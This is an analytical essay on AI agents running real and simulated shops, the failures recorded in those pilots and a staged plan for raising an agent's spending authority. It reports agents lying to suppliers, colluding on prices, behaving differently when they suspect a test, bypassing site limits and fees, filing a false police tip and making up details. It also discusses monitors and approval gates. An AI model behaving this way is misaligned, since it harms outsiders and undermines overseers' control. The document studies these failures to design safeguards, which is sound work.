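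A more serious objection is that many of the models knew the people they dealt with weren't real. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026), Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that lies to a simulated wholesaler might be honest with a real one, just as people can bluff at poker without cheating their friends.

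This defence works only if the model can tell a test from a real shop. Real shops have had plenty of oddities, and Claudius noticed some in its own. A model in that shop could reasonably have suspected a test and decided that a refund didn't matter, even though the customer was real. Fable 5 also objected to price-fixing whether or not the customers were real, calling it "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but then pursued it under the name "market stabilization" in the same run.

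Recognising a test can also make a model too cautious. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper that introduced Vending-Bench, including how it models demand for each product. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short Chinese report. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It came twelfth with $9,628, though Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of this. Its suspicions were partly correct, because the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers. An operator can learn little from this result about how Fable 5.2 would treat a supplier it believed was real.

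Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it expected a penalty, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had objected on ethical grounds. In one case, Opus 4.8 wrote that the plan was risky and probably against the rules. A table of results would show both models' refusals the same way, but a model that refuses because it expects a penalty may behave differently when it doesn't expect to be caught. Andon Labs raises a similar possibility about Fable 5, which lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud even when the company tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits may depend more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm it does.

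The remaining explanation is training. The differences between models under the same conditions are good evidence that it matters, though they don't show which part of it is responsible. Opus 5 colluded in all six of its Arena games and Opus 5.5 in none, so Anthropic apparently changed something that affected collusion but didn't stop the lies to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol was the first of OpenAI's GPT models that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers, while GPT-6 Astra did not lie to them.

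OpenAI has tested restraint more directly, by giving models a difficult or impossible task and checking whether they went beyond the target they had permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This is consistent with Astra's honesty in the vending simulation, but the source is a launch announcement, and a company has reason to feature a test on which its new model scores perfectly.

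TechFeed notes that Anthropic described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models days before the reports of its collusion. The description and the reports could both be accurate if Anthropic's tests included no competitors.

### A test that could tell the difference

A test of restraint needs a profitable violation that the agent can see and carry out, with the harm contained. Suppose an agent runs a stationery kiosk with a $200 limit on each order. The operator could arrange for a supplier to offer it a pallet of notebooks that costs more than the limit, and make sure the agent has a committed buyer and enough money on its card. The supplier would know about the test and return the payment, so nobody outside the test would lose anything.

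The operator also needs to run the same kiosk without the limit. Suppose the agent buys the pallet in 18 of 20 runs when no rule forbids it, and in none of 20 when the limit applies. It can recognise and complete the deal, so the limit stopped it. If it buys the pallet in only 2 of 20 runs without the limit, its obedience in the 20 runs with the limit is very weak evidence of restraint. Claudius might well have produced the second result, given how it treated the offer for Irn-Bru.

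Before counting a refusal or a violation, the operator should check that the text the scaffold sent to the model included both the offer and the limit, since the result would be distorted if either was missing. Andon Labs' definition of a lie uses this kind of check.

To find out whether the agent follows the rules only when it expects violations to be caught, the operator could tell it in half the runs that an accountant reviews every order, and not mention reviews in the other half. More violations in the runs with no mention of reviews would be a warning about any deployment in which the agent works mostly alone. In both conditions, the offer should arrive among ordinary emails in a working shop so that it doesn't look like a test. The operator can then search the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspected one, and report those runs separately.

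Simulated tests are cheap enough to repeat. A full year of Vending-Bench 2 costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, and a test like this needs only the few days around the offer. But even if an agent never broke the limit in 20 runs, it could plausibly still break it on as many as 14% of tempting offers, or about one in seven.

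## What the failures cost and who paid

In the pilots with real money, somebody had to bear the cost of each mistake, whereas an operator whose agent cheats a simulated supplier pays only for the computing. The table separates realised losses from averted ones.

| Case | Money at risk | Realised loss | Averted loss | What stopped it | External cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | A small shop's stock and cash | 17% of net worth on one day; profitable from October 2025 | An onion bet and an illegal job offer | Employees who objected | None known |
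| Andon Labs' seven machines | Unknown; one agent had about $1,001 | Unknown | $493,345 of goods by the agent's estimate; MacBooks at $5 | A warning, cancelled orders and an approval gate | Almost none; a reviewer stopped an email to MIT |
| Newsroom machine | $1,000 | Over $1,000 at one point, later "hundreds of dollars" | Price of a PlayStation | Journalists returned it | None known |
| AI Village | None held by agents | None, apart from running costs | None | Not applicable | Strangers' time; false claims sent to charities |
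| Andon Market | $100,000, plus a $270,000 lease | Balance down $40,000 by September, including set-up | Unknown | Unknown | Job applicants not told their boss was an AI |
| Andon Café | $21,000 to $28,000 | Balance down about $26,000 by June, including set-up | Unknown | Staff talked Mona out of some plans | Time of police, licensing officials and suppliers |
| Alpha Arena, two contests | $380,000 | About $124,000 | None known | Stop-losses limited some trades | None known |
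| Freysa | $47,000 prize pool | All of it, paid as a prize | None | Nothing | None known |
| Project Deal | Up to $6,900, plus the goods for sale | Unknown | None known | Nothing | None known |
| Fifteen small businesses | $15,000 | $89 per business for the best model | None known | Not applicable | None known |

### Why most losses stayed small

Most realised losses were small, mainly because operators had put in little money or stopped the worst deals. An employee refused to pay for the MacBooks, for example, and the newsroom's journalists sent the PlayStation back. The agents' own judgement did much less to limit losses. When agents could spend without asking, they often lost a large share of their money. The models in Alpha Arena lost about a third within weeks, and Freysa gave away everything.

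The agent that ran the Happy Hour deserves some credit for asking Andon Labs whether to revise the orders. But its message, reproduced in the safety report, lists customer loyalty as the first result and shows that someone called Craig had already warned the agent about its finances.

The same message gave the agent's balance as about $1,001, which may have included the $1,000 that Ben had paid with store credit. The agent had promised goods worth nearly 500 times that balance, so it could not have bought them even if nobody had cancelled the orders. The cancellations mainly saved Andon Labs from any legally enforceable claims by customers.

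In two of the pilots, agents spent without approval and lost little. Project Deal gave each agent only $100 and had it trade with colleagues' agents. In the fifteen businesses, the agents that lost the least hardly tried to sell anything. The office shop's steady profits from October 2025 are better evidence of improved judgement than these small losses, although a person still had to make every purchase.

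Operators also absorbed losses that might have closed an ordinary business. Andon Café was still open in November, five months after its budget had almost run out.

### Set-up, weak sales and mistakes

The café's falling balance reflects set-up costs, weak sales and the agent's mistakes. A competent manager would also have had to buy equipment and other necessities before opening, and on a quiet street could also have sold too little to cover rent and wages. Only the cost of the mistakes measures how badly the agent performed.

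According to PYMNTS, the café took in 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks, or about 3,100 a day. If that money went into the account shown on the wall, Mona had spent more than 325,000 kronor by June. Without a breakdown of the set-up costs, nobody outside Andon Labs can say how much of that went on mistakes.

Mona's odd orders were cheap, but mistakes that lost the café sales may have been more expensive. Suppose the café normally sells 20 sandwiches a day and makes 50 kronor on each after ingredients. Each day that Mona fails to order bread would cost it 1,000 kronor, a loss that would not appear in its purchase records.

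Supervision is another hidden cost. Andon Labs charged its vending agents for physical tasks but doesn't say how many hours its staff spent reading conversations and stepping in.

The machines' earnings would not have covered many hours of supervision. If 20% of their $14,000 in sales was left after paying for stock, they had $2,800 for everything else. At $40 an hour, that pays for 70 hours of supervision, or ten hours per machine. Reading the messages of more than 500 users probably took longer. The newsroom machine had a similar hidden subsidy, because *The Wall Street Journal* paid the salary of Joanna Stern, who looked after it.

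### False forms and other people's websites

An agent can harm outsiders even without a budget. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and it worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

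These incidents happened in evaluations and internal work, not in business pilots, but at least one kind could directly cost an outsider money. If an agent takes data from a website without paying the fee for it, the website's owner loses that money. A cap on the agent's spending wouldn't prevent this, and might give the agent a reason to avoid the charge.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had told to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips on unsolved homicides, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police did not receive the tip, which was marked as spam, and later found it in the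 site's records.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police complained of hearing nothing for months.

Anthropic may not have known about the tip for much of that time. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), the company found the incidents during a review of its models' activity that began in July. Slow detection is at least as worrying as slow reporting, because a company cannot warn anyone about an action it hasn't noticed.

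Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. It says it is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. Persistence explains the evaded fees well but the false tip less well, because nothing in the reports suggests that a restriction blocked Haiku's task. Haiku's instructions required it to invent something to do on a page for reporting information about a murder. A false tip was a foreseeable result, so the people who designed the test share the blame.

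Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. This seems to fairly describe what happened in Philadelphia, but the tip didn't reach the police because it was labeled as spam, which Anthropic didn't control. If a detective had read the tip and believed it, they might have spent days on it and raised a family's hopes.

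*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched off live web access for all its internal evaluations after the review. According to Сизов, access will stay off until the company is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. The suspension doesn't cover agents that other companies run on Claude, such as Luna.

### The dispute over consent

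Mona had already taken up officials' time in Stockholm. It drew the sketch for its outdoor seating permit without ever having seen the street outside the café, and the police sent the application back for revision. When it made a mistake with an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order.

These details come from Andon Labs' own account, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Willison finds the experiments interesting but thinks it unethical to run them in ways that "steal time from people" who never opted in. He considers the café agent's behaviour much worse than the AI Village's unwanted email to Rob Pike. Pike could delete the email, but a supplier has to deal with a mistaken order and an official has to assess an application.

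Willison wants a human operator to stay in the loop for any outgoing action that affects other people, but he doesn't ask for the experiments to end. The operator would spend the time needed to find the agent's mistakes, which seems fair because the operator chose to run the experiment and benefits from it.

The objection is strongest when an agent creates work that a competent person wouldn't have. A café needs a permit to put tables on the pavement, and the police assess applications as part of their job. Nobody normally asks for their consent before applying. But an official who assesses a sketch the agent made up is helping to test a language model, even if they don't know it. Suppliers likewise expect new customers and occasional changes to orders, but not repeated emergencies because an agent has forgotten what it bought.

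In these sources, Andon Labs does not answer Willison directly, but its stated reasons for running the pilots amount to a reply. The safety report says the company wants to expose problems before they can cause widespread harm. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Andon Labs designed the café as a "controlled experiment" and that the company says it is preparing for a future in which AI runs organisations on its own. Landymore reports that Hanna Petersson told the Associated Press the company wanted to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people. The company can also point to the protection it gives its staff.

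The argument for failing early is partly convincing. Companies already sell agents that can send emails and make purchases, so similar mistakes will happen whether or not Andon Labs runs a café. A few hours wasted in Stockholm could save officials, suppliers and others many more if they lead developers to fix a fault before millions of people use the same model.

But the argument justifies running the café, not letting Mona send messages without review. Andon Labs could have learned that Mona invents sketches by checking the sketch before it went to the police. It had already learned from such a review in 2025, when a human stopped the vending agent's email to MIT. Nobody at MIT had to read the email, and the company still published the draft as an example of poor judgement.

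Some things can be learned only by sending the message, such as whether Mona would respond sensibly to a rejected application. To test that, a reviewer could send a plausible application with an ordinary mistake in it, or ask someone who has agreed to help to play the official. This would be less realistic, and Andon Labs could reasonably say that it opened a real café to avoid such staging. But wanting realism is a weak reason for an operator to use the time of people who have no say in the test and aren't paid for it.

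Protecting the staff doesn't answer the objection either. The baristas knew that an AI was hiring them, and Andon Labs pays their wages whatever Mona does. The police and the suppliers had neither protection. The experiment was controlled in that Andon Labs could limit its own losses and review dismissals, but regulators still received emails that Mona had sent in employees' names. Willison's remedy would take some of Andon Labs' staff time and make the experiment slightly less realistic, and the company's published reasons don't justify putting the burden on outsiders instead.

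### Who has to keep an agent's promises

Outsiders who lose money because an agent misled them can't sue the agent, but they may be able to claim against the company that uses it. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada offered reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and according to a chatbot on its website, passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within days. The airline refused because its policy, set out on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, didn't allow claims after travel.

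Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

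Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The flights would have cost C$979.48 with the reduced fares, so Air Canada had to pay the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

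The requirement of reasonable reliance would protect an ordinary customer much better than a prankster. Suppose a customer buys a $300 keyboard because a shop's agent tells her it is returnable, and the shop then refuses to take it back. Her position is similar to Moffatt's. Ben's claim to his Happy Hour credit would be much weaker, because he neither relied on a believable statement nor lost any money. A claim that the agent had made a binding contract would raise other questions, such as whether Ben knew the offer was a mistake.

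The ruling has limited weight. Business Law Today notes that the ruling isn't a court decision, but treats the case as a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. Sookman (2024) describes it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law, which had mostly dealt with automated tools that follow a fixed program. The ruling also concerned false information, and didn't decide whether a company must honour a contract that an agent signs without permission, such as the security job Claudius tried to offer.

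Whether an operator is bound by what its AI agrees to matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can sign up for services and take bookings. If an operator tells an agent to arrange a café's electricity, the operator would struggle to argue later that the agent had no authority to agree to a contract. A job offer that the operator never authorised is a harder case, because the applicant sees only an email from the company and not the instructions that limit what the agent may promise.

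Even a clear right to compensation may be little use when the sum is small. Moffatt had to argue the case without a lawyer and waited 15 months from buying the tickets to get an order for C$812. Many people would give up sooner, and the company would keep money it owed. An official who spends half an hour on an invented sketch has lost no money and would have even less reason to bring a claim. Liability for false statements therefore does little to prevent the wasted time that Willison objects to.

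Smaller businesses will also become responsible for what agents do if their owners use platforms like Pion. Rivers held Air Canada responsible because the chatbot was part of its website. By the same reasoning, a florist who lets an agent run her shop would probably be responsible to customers for what it tells them, even if she could later recover money from Andon Labs. In the pilots so far, the operators had staff watching for absurd promises and could afford to honour a few that got through. A florist working alone might have to pay for such promises out of her own income.

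## How to raise an agent's budget in stages

Before a florist lets an agent run her shop, she should know the most it could lose between two checks of its work, because she can't stop a loss until somebody checks. This could be more than the money in its account, since the agent could also borrow, sign contracts and waste the time of people outside the shop. A graduated budget, which raises an agent's spending authority as evidence accumulates, can define each stage by this maximum loss.

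### The maximum loss

The maximum loss has four parts:

maximum loss = cash + credit + commitments + harm to outsiders

Cash is the money the agent can spend before the next review, plus any stock it could give away. Credit is what it can borrow, for example on a card, plus the store credit it can issue. A commitment counts at its full cost or the cost of getting out of it, whichever is lower. Harm to outsiders includes the time they lose.

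Suppose the florist's agent has $500 in the bank and $300 worth of flowers. It can also overspend on its card by $200, issue $100 of store credit, and sign a one-year delivery contract at $40 a month, so it could lose $1,580. If it can also email 50 strangers a day and somebody checks every three days, it could send 150 emails before anyone noticed. At five minutes each and $40 an hour, those emails would use up $500 of other people's time. The maximum loss is then $2,080, about four times the money in the bank.

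The $500 needs a separate limit. The florist can choose to risk her own $1,580, but being able to afford that loss doesn't entitle her to take up strangers' time. Some harms, such as a false tip to the police about a murder, can't sensibly be given a dollar value. She could require the agent to get approval for every message to someone who hasn't dealt with the shop before, whatever the rest of the budget allows.

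Commitments are easy to overlook. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them after the job, according to a company post quoted in Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*. Until it paid them, the shop owed money that its balance did not show. Luna's telephone agent also promised to call customers back although it couldn't make outgoing calls, by Luna's own account in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*. That promise did little harm, but no payment software could have caught it.

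A cap on each transaction doesn't limit the total. An agent that can spend $80 an order and place 40 orders a day can spend $9,600 between reviews if somebody checks its purchases every three days. The agent in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom had an $80 cap but only $1,000, so it would have run out of money first. An account that refills automatically wouldn't run out. Reviewing purchases daily would reduce the $9,600 to $3,200. A limit on total spending between reviews, such as $500, would reduce it further and also stop the agent from getting around the cap by splitting a large order into several small ones.

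These sums hold only if the review takes place and the reviewer notices the problem. If each review has a 50% chance of catching a problem, the problem will last for two review periods on average, and sometimes for many more. If a review is missed, the payment software can block all spending until somebody has signed off on the last period. Problems that the reviewer overlooks are harder to deal with, which is a reason to keep the limits well below what the owner could survive losing.

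### How much evidence a clean record provides

Suppose an agent makes a costly mistake in a fraction p of its transactions, and that the transactions are independent. The chance of n transactions in a row without a costly mistake is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of 300 such transactions in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An owner who sees 300 transactions without a costly mistake can therefore be fairly confident that the agent's rate of costly mistakes is below 1%, because an agent with a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

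If an agent has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Supporting a 1% bound therefore takes about 300 transactions with no failures, or roughly 470 with one.

If a failed transaction can lose at most $50, then 300 clean transactions limit the expected loss to 1% of $50, or $0.50 per transaction. If the cap rises to $500, the same record limits the expected loss only to $5. To bring that back to $0.50, the owner needs 3,000 clean transactions, enough to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

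An owner could reasonably accept the $5, since a $500 order should also earn more than a $50 one. She would then limit her losses to 1% of what the agent spends, and 300 clean transactions would be enough at any cap. But if the shop's profit is 5% of its spending, losing 1% of that spending would take a fifth of the profit.

Collecting 3,000 transactions takes 75 days at 40 orders a day, but 600 days at five a day. Anthropic's office shop went through three models in 2025, so a slow shop might never reach 3,000 on one model. Consumers' agents also make few purchases so far. *An AI Agent Is Not Your Next Customer* (Brodzinski, 2026) reports that agents ordered just four Uber rides in a quarter. DoorDash, which makes about 10 million deliveries a day, got several hundred orders from agents in a quarter. Even if a single model had placed all of those DoorDash orders, it would need about a year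 or more to reach 3,000.

### Why the count overstates safety

Transactions are rarely independent. Suppose an agent places 300 orders in 30 batches of ten, and each batch follows from a single conversation with a customer. The orders in a batch are either all good or all bad, depending on whether the agent judged the customer correctly. This record is closer to 30 trials than 300, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 10%, and the expected loss at a $50 cap could be as high as $5 per order.

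An owner can also fool herself by restarting the count after every failure. An agent that fails 1% of the time will eventually produce 300 clean transactions in a row, on average after about 1,900 attempts, or about seven weeks at 40 orders a day. The owner would then promote an agent with around 19 failures on its full record. Before she begins, she should decide how many transactions to count, and she should keep the failures in the record unless she has changed the agent.

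Attackers make the problem worse because they repeat whatever works. Freysa, the agent that guarded a cryptocurrency prize, refused 481 requests to release it. The 3/n rule then put its failure rate below about 0.6% and the expected loss on the next message below $300. Freysa released all $47,000 in response to the next message. The bound could still have been right, since a failure that unlikely can still happen. The game ended there, but in a running business a thief could keep sending a message that worked, and the failure rate for that thief's messages would jump to nearly 100%.

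A failure rate measured on small orders may not hold for large ones. A supplier has more reason to cheat on a $500 order than on a $50 one, and the agent has more to gain by lying. Several models lied or colluded in simulations when it was profitable, so an agent that was honest on small orders may have been honest only because it had little to gain by lying.

The count starts over when an agent switches to a new model. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments*, a software company's summary of Andon Labs' work, describes lying and price-fixing as getting worse in newer models. Later results are more mixed, since Claude Opus 5.5 rejected the kind of collusion that Opus 5 had joined. An owner therefore can't assume that an upgrade is safer or more dangerous than the old model. She can test the new model on the old one's difficult cases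 within hours. This would reveal obvious problems, but not those that arise in conversations the new model starts itself.

Evidence about the payment software still applies when the model changes. A card that rejects an $81 order will do so whichever model places it. This is a good reason to rely on such limits to prevent the worst losses and use the agent's record only to decide how much everyday spending to allow.

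### A plan in five stages

The florist could use a plan like the one below. Each stage requires six clean transactions for every dollar of the cap per order, which keeps the bound on expected loss at $0.50 per transaction.

| Stage | Cap per order | Cash between reviews | Credit and commitments | Maximum loss to the owner | Suppliers | Clean transactions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | None without approval | None | Close to zero | Any, but staff place the orders | None |
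| 2 | $50 | $250, reviewed daily | $50 of store credit | $300 | Five the owner has chosen | 300 |
| 3 | $100 | $1,000, reviewed twice a week | $200, cancellable within a month | $1,200 | Twenty the owner has checked | 600 |
| 4 | $200 | $3,000, reviewed weekly | $1,000, for up to three months | $4,000 | Up to five new ones a week | 1,200 |
| 5 | $500 | $10,000, reviewed weekly | $5,000, for up to a year | $15,000 | Up to 20 new ones a week | 3,000 |

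The maximum loss is this low only if the checkout software refuses sales below cost, since the agent could otherwise give away stock from earlier weeks. Refunds count against the cash limit because an agent that can no longer offer discounts might hand out refunds instead, as happened in Anthropic's office after Seymour Cash took over.

In stage 1, a person approves every purchase, refund and message to a supplier. The agent cannot lose money on its own, but its proposals still provide evidence. A request to buy 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove counts as a failure even if the person rejects it. From stage 2, the agent orders from the listed suppliers itself, and from stage 4 it can approach new ones in messages labeled as written by an AI.

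Leases, loans, hiring, dismissals and applications to officials need a person's approval at every stage, because they are too rare for the agent to build up a useful record. At one hire a month, 300 clean decisions would take 25 years. These decisions can also seriously harm people who never agreed to the florist's plan.

Only transactions that somebody has checked should count towards promotion. Checking 3,000 of them at a minute each would take 50 hours and cost $2,000 at $40 an hour. This is expensive for a small shop, so many owners would do better to stay at stage 3, where the agent can already handle most routine orders.

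#### Moving up

Before each promotion, the owner should pay testers to attack the agent for a week, with a reward that rises with the stage, perhaps from $100 before stage 2 to $2,000 before stage 5. A real thief would still have more to gain than the testers, because fooling a stage 5 agent could bring in up to $10,000. If an attack works, the owner fixes the weakness and the testers try variations on it. The owner promotes the agent only after the testers have failed for a full week.

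Before raising the limits, the owner also needs to know how the agent behaves with larger sums. She can arrange for it to receive offers sized for the next stage while the payment software still enforces the current limits. A stage 2 agent might receive a tempting $100 offer that it could secure dishonestly, such as by inventing a competing quote. If it does, the owner finds out at almost no cost. The supplier should know about the test and agree to take part.

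Profit alone shouldn't qualify an agent for a bigger budget, because the profit might come from misleading suppliers. The owner of a profitable shop also has a reason to want the increase, so she should write down the conditions for it before the stage begins and, if possible, leave the decision to somebody who doesn't gain from the expansion.

An insurer could fill that role, because it would pay for an overly generous decision. The Cognitive Revolution's notes on its interview with Andon Labs' founders suggest that insurance could play a significant part in AI adoption. With a bound of $0.50 per transaction and 40 transactions a day, expected losses could reach $7,300 a year. An insurer relying only on the agent's record would probably charge more than that at first and lower the premium as clean transactions added up.

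#### Moving down

An agent that tries to get around a limit should return to stage 1 immediately, even if the attempt fails. Examples include splitting an order to stay below the cap, using another person's name and opening an unapproved account. An ordinary mistake, such as buying too many roses, is only recorded as a failure. If the failures push the expected loss above $0.50 per transaction, the agent drops one stage.

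An agent drops at least one stage and restarts its count of clean transactions when it gets a new model or a major change to its instructions. At ten orders a day, it would need 300 days to collect the 3,000 clean transactions for stage 5, and the owner will probably want a better model before then. To avoid losing progress, the owner could keep the old model for purchases and use the new one for work that needs no spending authority, such as answering customers.

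### From an office fridge to a $100,000 shop

Andon Labs raised its agents' budgets much faster. The fridge in Anthropic's office was at stage 1 throughout 2025, because a person made every purchase. The second version of the newsroom machine could spend $1,000 in orders of up to $80, which puts it between stages 2 and 3. About four months after that machine gave everything away, Luna opened a shop with a $100,000 budget. That is more than six times the maximum loss at stage 5, not counting the $270,000 lease.

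Andon Labs said it made the move because "Running vending machines is too easy for them now," as quoted by Blockworks. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a later company post, likewise reports that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. This is evidence of competence, but a competent agent can still run a business dishonestly. Blockworks also reports that the company found its simulations convincing enough not to repeat the real-world tests, even though models formed cartels in some of those simulations. Under the florist's plan, the failure in the newsroom would have blocked promotion until a new version had withstood a similar attack.

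Andon Labs can reply that it was trying to find failures. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the company wants to automate every part of an organisation, and that the parts that don't work show how far away full automation is. A company that risks its own money to learn this can sensibly skip stages that a florist shouldn't. Luna also had less freedom than its budget suggests. Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases, Moneywise reports, and the shop's balance fell gradually over five months while staff could see it. The most Luna could have lost before anyone looked was probably far below $100,000.

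But approval gates can weaken without anyone deciding to remove them. Luna told Sherwood News that it had been too cautious at first, and that Leah Stamm, who approves some of its decisions, told it to do the analysis and stop deferring everything. Luna has made up details in interviews, so this may not be accurate. If it is, Luna gained freedom because its caution was inconvenient, rather than because it had a good record. A busy employee could understandably react as Stamm did, which is a reason to write the rules for promotion in advance.

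### Cards, accounts and signed permissions

Payment companies already sell some of the controls such a plan needs. Y Combinator's *Allowance*, a start-up's launch post, describes single-use virtual cards. The user can limit the amount, restrict what the agent buys and require approval, and the agent never sees the user's real card number. OpenAI's wallet similarly hides the real card.

A one-time card protects well against a supplier that stores the number and charges it again, but it doesn't cancel a contract. If an agent signs up for a year of deliveries and pays for the first month with a one-time card, the second payment will fail but the shop may still owe the money. The user also has to limit how many cards the agent can get, because 40 cards a day with $80 on each would let it spend the same $9,600 in three days.

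Other companies give the agent an account. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International, a payments company, has launched a business account that agents can use to move money under set permissions. A separate account is a simple way to limit how much cash the agent can lose, as long as the owner tops it up by hand and the bank doesn't allow an overdraft.

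A signed purchase mandate is a more precise form of permission. The owner's phone uses a cryptographic key to sign a statement such as "up to $80 on printer paper from this supplier by Friday". The payment system can check the signature, which becomes invalid if anyone alters the terms. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025, uses such mandates. They would stop a forged board resolution like Katherine Long's PDF from authorizing a purchase, because the PDF would not carry the owner's signature. They would offer less protection against someone who redefines the agent's goal. If the owner signs a mandate for "$500 of marketing", someone could still persuade the agent to buy a PlayStation with it.

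Aion, a finance platform for businesses, has the broadest control among these products. Its agent pays bills, follows up on invoices and prepares reports for closing the books (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aion Launches AI Agent for Business Finance, Banking, Payments, Cards & Credit*). A person has to approve every payment, signature, submission and outgoing message (AI AdValorem, 2026, *The AI Finance Desk*). The approver has to sign in to Aion and have the right to approve, so typing "yes" in a chat doesn't count. This requirement would have stopped the customers who copied an employee's Slack profile to buy MacBooks. Unlike a card limit, Aion's control also covers contracts and messages to outsiders. Approving every action takes a person's time, which makes this a stage 1 control.

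Banks may have trouble supporting the later stages. Two industry leaders told a conference that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software that acts as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). A bank can check that a payment comes from the right account and device, but the payment would pass that check even if somebody had tricked the agent. The bank would also need to know what the owner had allowed, which a signed mandate could show.

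### Is human oversight a mirage?

Andon Labs expects approval gates to disappear eventually. In its profile on Y Combinator's site, the company calls safety from human oversight "a mirage". Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that once agents are a thousand or more times faster than people, companies will have no incentive to keep people in the loop. Petersson added that people would quickly become a bottleneck, so automating only part of an organisation would bring limited gains. In a job advertisement on the same site, the company predicts that by 2027 the only software anyone will need around a model is the kind that aligns and controls it.

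This is a prediction about what companies will want. It could well come true, but it doesn't show that human checks fail when companies use them. At Andon Labs, human checks have stopped the MacBook orders and an absurd email to MIT. The company also promises in its safety report to keep such checks on high-stakes actions for now.

The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that human approval is unreliable. The newsroom machine's PlayStation purchase passed an approval gate. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot described people at Luna's shop as rubber-stamping its decisions, and a person who approves 40 orders a day will probably stop reading them carefully. An owner who relies on approval alone could believe she has a safeguard when every request is being approved.

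The argument about speed applies mainly to frequent decisions. A person who spends a minute on each order can approve 40 in 40 minutes. If an agent placed a thousand times as many, approving all 40,000 would take 667 hours. But if software enforced the limits on routine orders and passed only 1% of them to a person, the approvals would take less than seven hours. For a decision like signing a lease that binds the shop for three years, a day's delay would rarely matter.

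Andon Labs plans to replace human reviewers with automated monitoring. When it announced Pion, a platform that lets other owners hand their businesses to agents, the company acknowledged that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents and argued that strong automated monitoring has to come first, technews reports. But language models often make the same mistakes as the models they monitor, so the monitors need a track record too. An owner could run them alongside human reviewers and count how often they catch a problem that the reviewers found. If a monitor catches 300 varied problems without missing any, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate at about 1% at most, with the same reservations about attackers and new models. Until monitors have such a record, it makes sense to keep people for the rare, large decisions and let software enforce the limits on everything else.

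### What training on pilot records would reward

AI companies might also want to train models on the pilots' long records of agents making business decisions with real consequences. Engineers would score each record and adjust the model so that it became more likely to act as it did in the high-scoring ones, so what it learned would depend on how they scored the records.

The final bank balance is a poor score, though it is the most obvious one. Suppose an agent makes $100 and owes a customer a $3.50 refund. It ends with $96.50 if it pays and $100 if it ignores the customer, so training on the balance would favour ignoring the customer. The same score would reward inventing a competing quote or, if officials do reply faster to people, signing an employee's name on a licence application. Training makes profitable behaviour more common, so an agent could learn to do these things without any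 intention to cheat.

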